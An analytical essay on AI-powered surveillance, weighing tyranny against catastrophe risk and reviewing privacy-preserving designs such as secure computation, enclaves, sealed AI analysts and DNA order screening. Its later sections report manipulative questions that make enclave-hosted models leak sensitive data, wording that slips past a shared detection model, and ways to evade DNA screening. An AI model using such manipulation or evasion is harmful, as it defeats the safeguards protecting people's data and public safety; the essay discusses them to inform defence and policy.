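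Finding out whether the purchases reduced later unrest was harder, because the districts that bought the most AI were the ones that expected the most trouble. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to address this, since thunder or heavy rain can affect whether people come out to protest but does not depend on what the police have bought. They estimated which weather conditions tended to bring unrest, then compared how districts reacted to them. In districts whose stock of security AI was one standard deviation larger, the usual increase in unrest was about a quarter smaller. It was about half as large where the district had also bought more cameras. Cameras without AI had no clear effect, which suggests that the analysis made the difference.

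Facial recognition bought by hospitals, schools and other bodies outside the security agencies did not noticeably reduce unrest, which makes it less likely that the result merely reflects richer or better-run districts. But the estimate is imprecise, and its standard error is compatible with a reduction of anywhere from almost zero to about half. The records also end in 2020, before AI could read and summarise large numbers of private messages.

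The study by Beraja and colleagues supports, with moderate confidence, the conclusion that a government under pressure bought AI surveillance for political control and probably gained some control from it. However, the researchers explicitly don't attribute China's political stability mainly to AI. Fewer protests in a district do not prove that a regime has become harder to remove, and the data can't distinguish people who were afraid to protest from people the police had already arrested.

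Two further results are relevant to how long such a regime could last. Police departments that bought the technology hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the recruits went to desk jobs. Dictators have often fallen when their police or soldiers refused to act against a crowd, and a dictator with a smaller force depends on fewer people who might refuse. The purchases also helped the suppliers, which two years after a first contract of this kind had produced about 49 per cent more software than they otherwise would have and were three times as likely to start exporting. A government that buys these tools to control its own people can therefore help improve them and make them available to other governments.

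East Germany collapsed despite having one of the largest and densest surveillance networks in history. Knowing who its opponents were did not save the government once large numbers of people had turned against it. AI might have let the Stasi analyse its reports faster and stop dissident groups while they were small. But it would not have given people a reason to support the regime, or changed the fact that West Germany, across the border, was freer and richer.

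### Milder punishment and fewer coups

Surveillance would have benefits beyond protection from rare catastrophes. Bostrom points out that better social control could reduce crime and with it the need for harsh penalties. Suppose one burglary in ten leads to a five-year prison sentence, so that a burglar faces an average of six months in prison per burglary. If the police caught every burglar, a six-month sentence would give the same average. There would be fewer burglaries and shorter sentences.

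These gains would come every year, even if no one invented a civilization-destroying weapon. But surveillance only makes milder sentences possible, and legislators would still have to pass them. If a government caught every offender but kept the old penalties, its system would be far harsher than before. Bullock and colleagues raised the same problem with laws that legislators wrote expecting officials to often overlook violations.

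Surveillance could also protect free government. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that it could expose a group plotting a coup. This helps when the government is legitimate and the danger comes from outside it, for example from a few officers in one regiment. But a president who wants to cancel an election already controls the monitors, or can replace the people who do. The same cameras would then expose the judges and generals planning to stop him. Surveillance protects whoever is in office, so its effect on the risk of tyranny depends on whether would-be tyrants are more likely to be inside the government or outside it.

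### If citizens could watch the watchers

The science-fiction writer David Brin proposes reciprocal transparency, meaning that if cameras are going to be everywhere, citizens should be able to watch the watchers. Officials who knew that the public could see them would have as much reason to behave as the public has. The proposal directly addresses the problem of a hidden elite observing everyone else, and AI might make it more practical. Software that can search a million citizens' records could also search a ministry's contracts and the movements of its staff, which no newspaper could afford to do by hand.

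Letting citizens and officials watch each other doesn't give them equal power to act on what they see. Suppose a police officer and a protester film each other. The officer can use his recording to arrest the protester, search her home and bring charges. She can only publish hers and hope that an editor, a judge or the voters will act on it. That may be enough if the courts are independent and the elections are real. If the ruler controls both, the officer won't be prosecuted even if her recording shows him committing a crime.

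Reciprocal transparency therefore works best where it is least needed. The oversight board that checked the NSA's claims against classified files shows that such transparency is valuable, but also that it is fragile, because the board had one member left by 2026.

A security service also could not safely reveal everything it does. If the public could see where officers were and what triggered the software's alarms, plotters could see it too. But whatever the service hid from plotters would also be hidden from the public, which would let officials misbehave without being seen, and the most important decisions would probably be the first to be hidden.

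Equal visibility would not protect unpopular people from their neighbours either. Bostrom worries that ubiquitous surveillance could let an intolerant majority impose its views on every part of life, because people with unusual beliefs could no longer stay anonymous. Even if a religious minority of 1 per cent could see everything the other 99 per cent did, the majority could boycott its members, sack them or drive them out of town, and the minority could hardly do the same in return.

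### Weighing two small yearly chances

Both dangers may have a low probability in any given year, but low probabilities add up. If an event has a constant chance *p* of happening each year, its chance of happening at least once in *N* years is:

*1 − (1 − p)ᴺ*

Suppose the chance of civilizational devastation without universal surveillance is 0.1 per cent a year, or 9.5 per cent over a century. If surveillance halves the yearly rate, roughly the reduction calculated earlier for a system that stops 99 per cent of attempts, the chance over a century falls to 4.9 per cent.

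Against this stands the extra chance of a lasting tyranny that the system creates. Let *d* be the yearly chance of devastation without surveillance, *s* the share of it that surveillance removes, and *t* the yearly chance of tyranny that surveillance adds. Let *D* and *T* stand for how bad each outcome would be. If nothing else matters, surveillance is worthwhile only if:

*d × s × D > t × T*

With the figures above, *d × s* is 0.05 per cent a year. The last column of the table shows how much worse than devastation a tyranny would have to be for surveillance to do more harm than good.

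| Yearly chance of tyranny added | Chance within a century | Break-even value of *T / D* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 0.5% | 10 |
| 0.05% | 4.9% | 1 |
| 0.2% | 18% | 0.25 |

The first row is roughly Caplan's 5 per cent spread evenly over a thousand years. At that rate, surveillance would be worthwhile unless a tyranny was more than ten times as bad as devastation. In the last row, surveillance would do more harm than good even if a tyranny was only a third as bad as devastation.

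How bad each outcome is depends largely on how long it lasts. Suppose the world would take 50 years to recover from devastation, and that a year under tyranny is as bad as a year of recovery. A tyranny that lasted 40 years, about as long as East Germany did, would be 0.8 times as bad as devastation. With an added risk of 0.05 per cent a year, surveillance would be narrowly worthwhile. A tyranny that lasted a thousand years would be 20 times as bad as devastation, and surveillance would fail the test even in the first row of the table. If a year of tyranny were only a tenth as bad as a year of recovery, a thousand-year tyranny would be twice as bad as devastation, and surveillance would pass only in the first of the table's three rows.

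Counting years in this way understates the harm of devastation, because about 1.2 billion people would die at Bostrom's threshold and recovery would not undo their deaths. But survivors could rebuild, which might be impossible under a permanent tyranny.

The comparison changes again if an attack would kill everyone, since extinction is as permanent as any tyranny could be. At the rates in the middle row, surveillance would cut the chance of extinction from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent a year and add a 0.05 per cent annual chance of tyranny. The average wait before one or the other happened would still be a thousand years, but half of the extinctions would be replaced by tyrannies. Anyone who thinks that an oppressed humanity is better than none, or that even a very stable regime might fall one day, should therefore prefer surveillance.

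Nobody knows the real rates. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* judges lasting totalitarianism to be less likely than some other global catastrophes, though with great uncertainty. But that judgement, like Caplan's, concerns the future as a whole, while the formula uses the additional risk from building a worldwide surveillance system. That additional risk could be much higher than the risk in a world that never built one. The Chinese evidence suggests that such a system would help a regime suppress protest, but it does not give a yearly probability of permanent rule.

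Each danger can also increase the other. A devastating attack could lead to tyranny, because frightened survivors might accept a ruler who promised to prevent another. Surveillance that stopped the attack would therefore reduce both risks. But if oppression radicalises people, as Ćirković suggests, tyranny would increase the number of would-be destroyers.

Even if we don't know the rates, we can see from the formula why it matters so much whether people can get rid of the system. *T* grows with the length of the tyranny, so a safeguard that cut its expected length to a tenth would help the case for surveillance about as much as one that made tyranny ten times less likely.

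## Can threats be detected without officials seeing private lives?

The sniffer dog in Garfinkel's example reveals only one fact about a bag. If a national surveillance system worked the same way, officials would learn who was preparing an attack and nothing about anyone else. Such a system could stop as many attacks as the High-tech Panopticon, but a tyrant who seized it would have no records of people's private lives to search. In the earlier comparison of risks, the system would lower *t*, the yearly chance of tyranny that surveillance adds, without lowering *s*, the share of the danger that surveillance removes.

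Such a system would still expose the innocent people it wrongly flagged, but it would leave everyone else alone. Software would also have a harder job than a dog does, because a dog can smell explosives, while evidence of a plot is scattered among the purchases, messages and journeys of ordinary life.

### The parts of a private letter

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) gives a general account of how to extract one fact from such a mixture. Garfinkel co-wrote it, and it credits Drexler with suggesting the term "structured transparency", so all three works belong to one school of thought. Its definition covers who may learn an agreed fact, when they may learn it and what they may do with it. The secret ballot is an old example, because everyone learns the total without learning how a neighbour voted.

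Three problems usually make it hard to detect threats without exposing private lives. The copy problem is that anyone who receives information can copy it and use it for something else. The bundling problem is that one fact tends to come attached to others. A doorman who only needs to know whether a woman is old enough to come in also sees the name and address on her driver's licence, and he wouldn't trust a date of birth cut out of the card. The recursive oversight problem is that an overseer who prevents misuse has to see the data too, and so needs oversight as well.

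Trask and colleagues divide the solution into five components, which they illustrate with a letter.

1. Input privacy means that people can process information without seeing it. The envelope lets the post office deliver a letter unread.
2. Output privacy means that whoever receives a result can't work backwards to the private information behind it. The writer achieves this by leaving sensitive matters out of the letter.
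3. Input verification means that the recipient can check where the information came from, as with a signature.
4. Output verification means that the recipient can check that nobody interfered with the processing, as with an unbroken wax seal.
5. Flow governance means that everyone with a legitimate stake has a guarantee that the agreed use will continue. The letter travels in a safe, and only the recipient knows the combination.

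The sniffer dog provides the first two, since the bag stays shut and a bark reveals little about what else is inside. It doesn't provide the fifth, because a police chief can have the dog retrained to find cannabis and the bag's owner has no say.

### Computing with data that nobody can read

Secure multiparty computation lets several parties calculate something from their combined data without showing one another the data. Suppose three clinics want to know how many patients in their town have an unusual pneumonia, which might be the first sign of an attack. They have 4, 7 and 2 cases. Each clinic splits its number into three random-looking parts that add up to it, counting only the last two digits of the sum. It keeps one part and sends one to each of the other clinics.

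| Clinic | True count | Part for A | Part for B | Part for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 31 | 58 | 15 |
| B | 7 | 82 | 9 | 16 |
| C | 2 | 45 | 20 | 37 |
| Sum, last two digits | | 58 | 87 | 68 |

Each clinic adds up the parts it holds and announces the sum. The three sums add up to 213, and the last two digits are the correct total, 13. Clinic B can learn nothing about the other clinics' counts from the 58 it received from A and the 20 it received from C. More elaborate versions can compute anything a computer can, but the parties have to exchange far more messages. Homomorphic encryption instead lets one computer work directly on encrypted data, but it needs heavy computation even for simple tasks.

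These methods protect the inputs and do nothing for the output. If clinics A and B compare notes, they can subtract their own 11 cases from the total and learn that C had 2. Differential privacy addresses this by adding random noise to the published result. For any two databases that differ only in one person's record, and any possible result, it guarantees that:

*chance of the result with one database ≤ e^ε × chance of the result with the other*

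The smaller ε (epsilon) is, the less anyone can learn about a single person. *Privacy Preserving Randomized Controlled Trials*, published on Facebook's research site, uses secure computation to hide the inputs and noise to protect the output.

Differential privacy suits a health agency that wants to spot an outbreak, but it can't help the police find one plotter, because it is designed to hide individuals. With the privacy parameter ε at 0.1, a strict setting, a detector that flagged 0.1 per cent of innocent people could flag at most 0.11 per cent of plotters. To flag 99 per cent of plotters, it would need an ε of at least 6.9, which lets one person's record change the chance of a flag almost a thousandfold. Any system that picks out individuals must therefore give up this form of protection for them.

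A zero-knowledge proof lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Alice claims she has coloured a map with three colours so that no neighbouring countries match. She covers every country with a card. Bob chooses a border, and Alice lifts the cards on either side to show two different colours. She then swaps the three colours around at random, covers the map again and lets Bob choose another border. Bob never learns enough to reconstruct her colouring. But if Alice is lying, at least one border has the same colour on both sides. On a map with 20 borders, Bob has at least a 1 in 20 chance of finding it each round. After 200 rounds, a liar has less than a 1 in 25,000 chance of going undetected.

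Software replaces the cards with "commitments", digital envelopes whose contents the sender can't change after sealing them. With such a proof, a woman could show that she is over 18 without giving her name or birthday. Checking a proof usually takes much less work than repeating the calculation behind it, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026).

A more direct approach is to use a secure hardware enclave, a walled-off part of a computer chip that encrypts its own memory so that even the computer's owner can't read the data inside. Before sending any data, a user can ask the enclave for an "attestation", which is a digital fingerprint of the program it is running, signed with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The user then knows which program will handle the data, as long as the manufacturer is honest and nobody has broken into the chip.

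Enclaves are far faster than cryptography for running AI. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites a multiparty cryptographic system that needs about five minutes to produce each token, or piece of a word, with a fairly small language model. A 100-token answer would take over eight hours. The paper also cites benchmarks in which an enclave slows a model by less than 7 per cent. This speed gap explains why cryptography handles narrow searches while proposals for open-ended detection rely on hardware.

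### One phone near three banks

The best worked example of a narrow search is the FBI's High Country Bandits investigation. The FBI knew that the same robbers had probably struck three banks, but not who they were. It obtained lists of the phones that had been near each bank at the time of the robbery, about 150,000 in all, and found only one phone that was on every list. Its owner was one of the robbers. The FBI had also obtained the phone numbers of everyone else on the lists, and the public has no established way to learn what happened to those numbers.

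*Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford, 2016) shows how investigators could get the same answer without reading the lists. Several government agencies, each with its own keys, must take part in the search.

1. The agencies start with lists in which each phone number is locked with all their keys. This first kind of lock is randomised, so the same number looks different every time it appears.
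2. Each agency in turn removes its own lock and adds a temporary one of a second kind, which always turns the same number into the same code.
3. Once every agency has done this, a phone that appears in all the lists has the same unreadable code in each. The agencies compare the codes.
4. They unlock only the codes that appear in every list.

If the search produces many more matches than expected, any agency can delete its temporary key so that nobody learns any of the numbers. The researchers first proposed the method in *Catching Bandits and Only Bandits*, where a trial with 150,000 entries took almost two hours. Their improved version took 10.5 minutes, a short delay for an investigation that takes days.

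The number of names revealed depends on the query as well as the cryptography. If three banks were robbed in a city with a million phones, and the list of phones near each bank held a random 50,000, about 125 phones would appear on all three lists by chance. If the banks lay along one commuter route, the number could run into thousands. Robbers who strike in distant towns are much easier to isolate.

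Segal and colleagues also adapt contact chaining, the method the NSA used on its phone records. If the average person is in touch with 30 others, a search that extends three steps from a suspect reaches 27,000 people. If one of those contacts is a popular pizza restaurant, the search reaches everyone who ordered a pizza there. In the private version, phone companies produce an encrypted list of the 27,000 contacts, which took under two minutes in tests. The agencies can then read only the names that also appear on another suspicious list.

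Tax inspectors can use a similar approach. Garfinkel describes a protocol that compares companies' encrypted accounts and reveals only mismatches between one firm's recorded purchases and another's recorded sales. He believed the Estonian government had used it.

All these searches start with a precise question. The robbers had already robbed three banks, so the police knew which lists to compare. Someone preparing a first attack has left no such trail. Investigators could look for people who had bought certain laboratory equipment, ordered certain DNA and read certain papers, but most of the matches would be biologists. Encryption would protect everyone outside the overlap, but those biologists would still be identified.

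### Proving that officials followed a secret rule

When a security agency keeps its rules secret, the public can't tell whether officials follow them. Garfinkel credits Joshua Kroll with a solution to this problem. The talk abstract *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning* describes the method, which uses commitments and zero-knowledge proofs to create a log that anyone can check.

Suppose an agency uses a secret rule to choose which airline passengers to search. A court reviews and approves the rule, and the agency then publishes a cryptographic commitment to it, which fixes the rule without revealing it. For each passenger, the agency also publishes commitments to the data it used and the decision it reached, along with a zero-knowledge proof that the approved rule, applied to that data, gives that decision. Anyone can confirm that the agency applied the same rule to every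 passenger, without learning the rule or anything about the passengers. An official who picked out his former wife when the rule didn't select her would be unable to produce a valid proof.

The method can't detect an official who looks at a file and logs nothing, so it works only where software makes unlogged access impossible. It also can't show that the data were true. Garfinkel says an agency could also prove certain formal properties of its rule, including some kinds of fairness, but a court or legislature would have to decide which kind of fairness matters.

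Researchers also disagree about whether the rules should be secret at all. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes proofs that officials obeyed the rules for opening encrypted data, even when those rules are secret. Segal and colleagues instead propose an "openness principle", which requires that any procedure touching the private information of people under no suspicion be public and unclassified, and permits secrecy only about the details of a particular case. Their principle is safer for a system that covers a whole population, because voters can't object to a rule they have never seen, even if they have proof that officials obeyed it.

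### Drexler's sealed analyst

Drexler wants to detect plots that nobody yet suspects, using a system with six parts. Redaction strips identifying details from data and restores them only with permission. Rate control limits how many questions investigators can ask, and query filtering limits what they can ask about. Time windows can open recent records while sealing old ones. Pattern discovery uses AI to search rich data inside a secure environment and report only what matters. Overseers hold revocable permissions, which can require several keyholders to agree before anyone takes a sensitive step.

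His design against domestic threats, such as bombings and bioterrorism, puts these together in six parts.

1. AI systems inside a secure boundary have access to rich sources of information.
2. They can follow any clue, but can report only specific signs of a threat.
3. Human investigators can ask only permitted questions about particular cases.
4. The number and scope of those questions are limited.
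5. Substantial evidence of a serious threat unlocks more information, much as a subpoena would.
6. Decision-makers receive a focused report on which they can act.

The limits on how many files investigators can open are strong. If they could open 10,000 a year in a country of 60 million people, they would need 6,000 years to read everyone's. But those limits don't apply to the AI, which may already have read every file. In the three-bank search, the phone lists never exist together in readable form, but Drexler's AI reads raw data, so somebody has to gather that data and store it where the AI can reach it. Anyone who can rewrite the AI's reporting rules or break through the boundary gets the archive that a tyrant would want.

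Drexler has a good reason to accept this. The people who designed the three-bank search knew what they were looking for, whereas an unknown plotter might give himself away through a combination of clues that no one thought to list. Recognising that combination takes judgement, and running a capable AI model entirely under encryption is still far too slow. Drexler acknowledges that large systems of this kind would be complex, hard to make reliable and hard to trust. He does not say who would decide what counts as a serious threat.

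### An AI model as go-between

In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues at Google (2025) examine how people could trust an AI model with secrets. They start with an old puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their fortunes. Cryptographers solved it long ago, but the researchers propose that the two could instead agree on an AI model, its exact instructions, the form of the inputs and the permitted answers, in this case only "first" or "second". The model reads both figures, gives its answer and retains nothing.

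This method is clumsy for comparing two numbers, but it also works for questions that nobody can write as a formula. One proposed example is a landlord who worries about damage to business premises. A model examines the day's camera recordings and may answer only "yes", and only if the property has suffered severe damage. The landlord and tenant both approve the instructions in advance and both receive any alert, but the landlord never sees the tenant at work.

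The arrangement works only if the model keeps no memory of what it reads, information flows only along agreed and checkable paths, and the model is competent and honest. Shumailov and colleagues say that developers can so far meet these conditions only in part, and that the resulting guarantees are weaker than mathematical proofs. To test competence, they asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to check solutions to 1,000 map-colouring puzzles, and it was right only 35 per cent of the time. Much stronger models have since replaced it, and even this one did better when it wrote a program to do the checking. The test mostly shows that exact problems should go to ordinary software and only questions of judgement to a model.

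Duddu and He have built a working prototype. They ran three open-weight models inside an enclave and had them answer questions about documents without revealing names or other details marked as sensitive. They trained the models to resist manipulation, and a separate model checked every answer and rewrote any that revealed too much.

| Measure, for questions about a document | Enclave alone | With added protections |
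|---|---|---|
| Answers to manipulative questions that leaked something | 59–100% | 1–3% |
| Match with the correct answer (1 is perfect) | 0.64–0.81 | 0.62–0.80 |
| Time for an ordinary answer | 2–3 seconds | 11–12 seconds |

The first row shows that an enclave alone is not enough, because it stops the computer's owner from looking inside but does not stop a user from tricking the model into revealing information. The remaining leaks also add up over repeated attempts. If 3 per cent of attempts succeed and each is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 95 per cent chance of learning something, while someone limited to five attempts has a 14 per cent chance. Drexler's limit on the number of questions would therefore reduce the risk considerably.

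Searching a database is slower. An observer who can see which records a computer opens can guess what it is looking for, so the prototype reads every record in the same order for every question. This cut the observer's success in identifying a relevant record from 63 to 5 per cent. But it takes two or three seconds per record, and Duddu and He consider more than 100,000 records prohibitive. At two seconds each, one short record for each of 60 million people would take a single machine almost four years. If the work could be divided evenly, about 1,400 machines could do it in a day. A government could afford that many, but continuous video of everyone would require far more.

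Commercial services are moving the same way. Microsoft's Azure cloud already runs language models in enclaves and publishes a policy that lets users check which model and instructions it has approved, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026).

A sealed AI could also examine the government itself, reading a security agency's complete internal records and reporting only where they contradict what officials have told the public. It could check claims like the one about 54 thwarted attacks as soon as officials made them, without revealing the agency's genuine secrets. But sealed channels would serve conspirators equally well, since companies fixing prices or officers planning a coup also need a go-between that can't betray them.

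### Who chooses the question

The landlord in Shumailov and colleagues' example could misuse his system by changing one sentence in the model's instructions to ask whether the tenant had held a union meeting. The cameras and the enclave would work as before, and the answer would still be a single word. Restricting the output limits how much officials learn from each question, but not what they may ask. Trask and colleagues acknowledge this problem when they write that one must always ask, "ideal for whom?"

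An attestation would show the tenant that the instructions had changed, and he could then refuse to take part. A citizen who notices the same change in a national system can complain but can't withdraw, so she needs keyholders who can refuse on her behalf. Segal and colleagues rely on such refusals when they divide the keys among several agencies, but a president who appoints the heads of all those agencies controls all the keys. Giving some keys to courts, opposition parties or foreign bodies would be safer. A watchdog with one remaining member, like the American board in 2026, would be a poor choice. Dividing the keys slows function creep, because each new use needs every keyholder's consent, but it can't stop a use they all favour.

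Errors are also harder to correct when nobody can see the data. If a model outputs only "yes", an officer can't judge whether the alert makes sense without opening the file. When the alert is false, that exposes an innocent person's private life. If the system also reports its evidence, it reveals more about everyone it flags. Neither design shows officials the threats that the model misses. And if every agency uses the same model, a plotter who finds wording that it misclassifies can get past all of them.

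The hardware is another weak point. Shumailov and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes work out an enclave's secrets from outside by timing its operations or measuring its power use and electromagnetic signals. The time a language model takes to reply also gives a clue to the length of its answer, so Duddu and He pad every answer to a fixed length, but their study doesn't cover attacks on the chip itself. Their prototype uses Nvidia's H100 AI chip, which Shumailov and colleagues wrote in 2025 did not keep data in its memory confidential in the way that ordinary processors' enclaves do. That risk may be acceptable for a business, but an enclave that handled a whole nation's raw data would attract the best-funded attackers in the world.

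Some people might still censor themselves even if the technology worked perfectly. The Wikipedia readers in Penney's study were reacting to what they believed about surveillance, and most people would have to take officials' word that no human will look, because very few can check a cryptographic proof. Penney's data can't show whether such a promise would help, because the programmes in the news made no such promise. The scope of the search probably matters more than the encryption. A traveller who knows that sniffer dogs detect only explosives can pack anything else without worrying about them, but someone who knows only that an AI reads her messages for "signs of a threat" has to guess what it might misread, and may avoid whole subjects.

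### Scanning on people's own devices

The dispute over child abuse images has tested these ideas politically. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient can read a message, so a company can check its contents only on one of their devices. In 2021 Apple announced that before uploading photographs to iCloud, iPhones would compare them with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. With the planned cryptographic matching technique, which is related to the three-bank search, Apple would have learned nothing about photographs that did not match. It could have examined matches only after an account had accumulated a number of them.

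The plan offered impressive input privacy, in Trask and colleagues' terms, but critics attacked its governance. A phone that can look for one list of images can also look for a different one, and the critics expected governments to demand additions, such as political cartoons or pictures of a banned protest. Apple promised to refuse such demands, but it postponed the plan within weeks and abandoned it the following year.

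A proof like Kroll's could have answered part of the criticism by showing that every phone used the same list and that nobody had secretly changed it. But because Apple couldn't publish the pictures, the public would still have had to trust the child-protection organisations that supplied the fingerprints to include only abuse images.

The same dispute has lasted longer in the European Union. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that would have required companies to scan private messages for abuse material. *An uncertain path forward*, a briefing by the law firm Freshfields, recounts that many condemned the proposal as mass surveillance and as incompatible with end-to-end encryption. In November 2025 the member states agreed on a version that would let each company decide whether to scan, according to TechRadar's *A disaster waiting to happen*. The European Parliament would make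 scanning compulsory, but only where there is reasonable suspicion of a crime, according to *Chat Control is in the final stretch* by EDRi, a network of groups that campaign against the proposal. Parliament therefore wants targeted surveillance, while the member states would permit mass surveillance by private companies. heise online's *Partial victory with a catch* reports that negotiators have again failed to agree and that encrypted chats are among the main obstacles.

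From 2021, a temporary exemption from EU privacy law let companies such as Microsoft and Meta scan messages voluntarily. It lapsed after 3 April 2026, as Digital Watch's *EU interim ePrivacy derogation for voluntary CSAM detection expires* records. The member states had wanted to extend it unchanged until 2028, but members of the European Parliament insisted on changing its scope, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail*. On 9 July, Parliament adopted amendments to a new temporary exemption (European Parliament, *Temporary derogation from the ePrivacy directive*, 2026). In a statement in a Council of the EU document (2026) signed on 24 July, France accepted the text so that alerts to the authorities could resume. It added that the permanent law was a separate matter and that nobody should pre-empt a panel of encryption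 experts due to report in November.

The lapse in April shows that an expiry date can end a monitoring programme, at least for a while, if a legislature refuses to renew it on the old terms. The dispute as a whole is less encouraging about detecting terrorist plots this way. Known abuse images are close to the ideal target, because they are illegal almost everywhere and software can compare them with a fixed list, yet Apple still couldn't win enough trust to begin. There is no list of known plots to compare messages with, so an AI would have to interpret what people meant, which would produce more errors and give the authorities more room to widen the search.

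### The four questions

| Question | Private matching of records | AI reading data in an enclave | Image matching on phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which threats does it stop? | Those that investigators can describe in advance | Potentially unknown plots, if the AI is good enough | Sharing of known images |
| Who learns what about whom? | Agencies learn the names that match | Officials learn what the AI may report, while the AI reads everything | The company learns of repeated matches |
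| How easily can someone turn it to repression? | Every keyholder must agree to a new search | Whoever controls the instructions can change the target | Whoever controls the list can change the target |
| How does it fail? | Innocent matches, or collusion among keyholders | Misjudgements, manipulation or a broken chip | False matches, or offenders who switch to another app |

Structured transparency can also reduce dangers that watching citizens can't. Drexler points out that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other fly over military sites with restricted cameras and inspect missile factories a limited number of times. Each side learned enough to trust an agreement while keeping its other secrets. Garfinkel expects better tools to make more such treaties possible, and inspectors of AI data centres could use those tools too. Governments have more reason to accept strict limits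 on these inspections than on domestic surveillance, because they are inspected themselves.

The designs also differ in what happens when one safeguard fails. If one keyholder in the three-bank search loses a key or refuses to use it, the search stops and the names stay hidden. An attacker who steals one key can't read anything without the others. But if someone breaks into an enclave full of raw data, everything inside is exposed at once, and the people in the data may never find out.

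## Can controls on chips, DNA and other inputs replace watching people?

Controls on materials don't require data about everybody, unlike a surveillance system, even a sealed one that reports only signs of a plot. To stop people from building nuclear bombs, governments track plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which take a large industrial plant to make. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit such plants, measure the material and compare the totals with the operators' records. They don't need to monitor households, because nobody can enrich enough uranium for a bomb at home.

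An input that few suppliers provide and that a dangerous project can't do without is called a chokepoint. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose treating advanced AI chips much as states have treated uranium, and they point to the screening of DNA orders as another model. A chokepoint can replace surveillance of the public only under these conditions:

1. The project needs the input, and nothing else will do.
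2. There are few suppliers, and all of them cooperate.
3. Inspectors can find the input and measure it.
4. Most people have no use for it, so checking the buyers exposes few private lives.
5. The amount needed does not shrink much over time.

Fissile material comes close to meeting all five conditions, but this was partly luck. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024), a Cambridge master's dissertation, quotes the physicist Emilio Segrè as saying that the plans for the atomic bomb would have failed if a few nuclear measurements had differed by a factor of two. Different values could also have made a bomb easier to build. The materials for Bostrom's hypothetical bomb, which are glass, metal and a battery, completely fail the second and fourth conditions. DNA and AI chips fall somewhere between those materials and fissile material.

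### How suppliers screen DNA

AI can help someone design a virus on a computer, but the design does no harm until somebody makes the genetic material. Most laboratories order it from specialist companies. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the screening of these orders to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus chemically. Companies had their own screening software by the mid-2000s.

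To screen an order, a DNA supplier compares it with a database of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If part of the order matches, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Many suppliers do this voluntarily, but Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, argues in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a firm that skips the checks may win the order. He has a commercial interest in making his rivals bear the same costs, but he is right that one careless supplier can undo everyone else's work.

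Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set out the goals of the non-profit Sentinel Bio for 2030. They want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose the industry only just meets both goals, and the 90 per cent applies to the firms that screen. If a plotter picks a supplier at random, the chance that his order gets through is:

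*1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 28 per cent*

A plotter with a 28 per cent chance of success at any one supplier has an 81 per cent chance if he can try five. If the first refusal brings the police, his chance stays at 28 per cent, so reporting matters about as much as refusing. A plotter who knows which firms don't screen will succeed every time, so Monrad and colleagues also want to keep that information from him.

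### Hiding both the order and the list of hazards

Screening DNA orders could expose a drug company's unpublished designs to outsiders, and publishing the full list of dangerous sequences would help attackers choose one. SecureDNA, which AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) lists as a free screening tool, uses cryptography to keep both the designs and the list secret. Its method resembles the three-bank search, in which investigators compared encrypted phone numbers.

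1. The customer's or supplier's computer cuts the order into short pieces and disguises each one with a random number.
2. Several servers, each holding part of a secret key, transform the disguised pieces without being able to read them.
3. The computer removes the disguise, which leaves a code that depends only on the piece and the key.
4. The system compares this code with codes that SecureDNA has made from its list of hazards using the same key.

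If *x* is a number that represents one piece, *r* is the random disguise and *k* is the key, the steps are:

*x → xʳ → (xʳ)ᵏ → xᵏ*

Someone who knows *r* can reverse its effect and obtain *xᵏ*. Working backwards to *k* is infeasible in the number system used, so nobody can make codes for new pieces without the servers' help. The servers must also limit how many pieces anyone can submit, since unlimited guesses would gradually reveal the list.

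The method hides the order from the people who run the screening, but the supplier must still read it to make the DNA. The method also finds only hazards on its list, and better encryption would not change that. Gammack warns that AI could redesign a sequence so that it no longer resembles a known hazard but keeps its dangerous function, or could split a design into parts that look harmless separately.

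### The new American rules

The White House issued a National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its requirements. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and machines for making them, from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers and use an approved tool to screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code. They must report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

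The largest gap is that the policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and a lone attacker is unlikely to have a federal grant. Suppliers with both federally funded and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but those with only private customers have little reason to. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports other gaps that scientists described to *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said a plotter could order many short fragments from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins said people can also alter existing DNA without synthesising any. Monrad and colleagues accept that screening gene-length orders is no longer enough by itself, because new methods can assemble genomes from short pieces.

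Congress could close the funding gap. A Senate bill would direct the Commerce Department to make DNA suppliers screen their orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA suppliers have signed an open letter calling for a law of this kind. The AI companies would bear little of the cost, because the duty would fall on the DNA suppliers.

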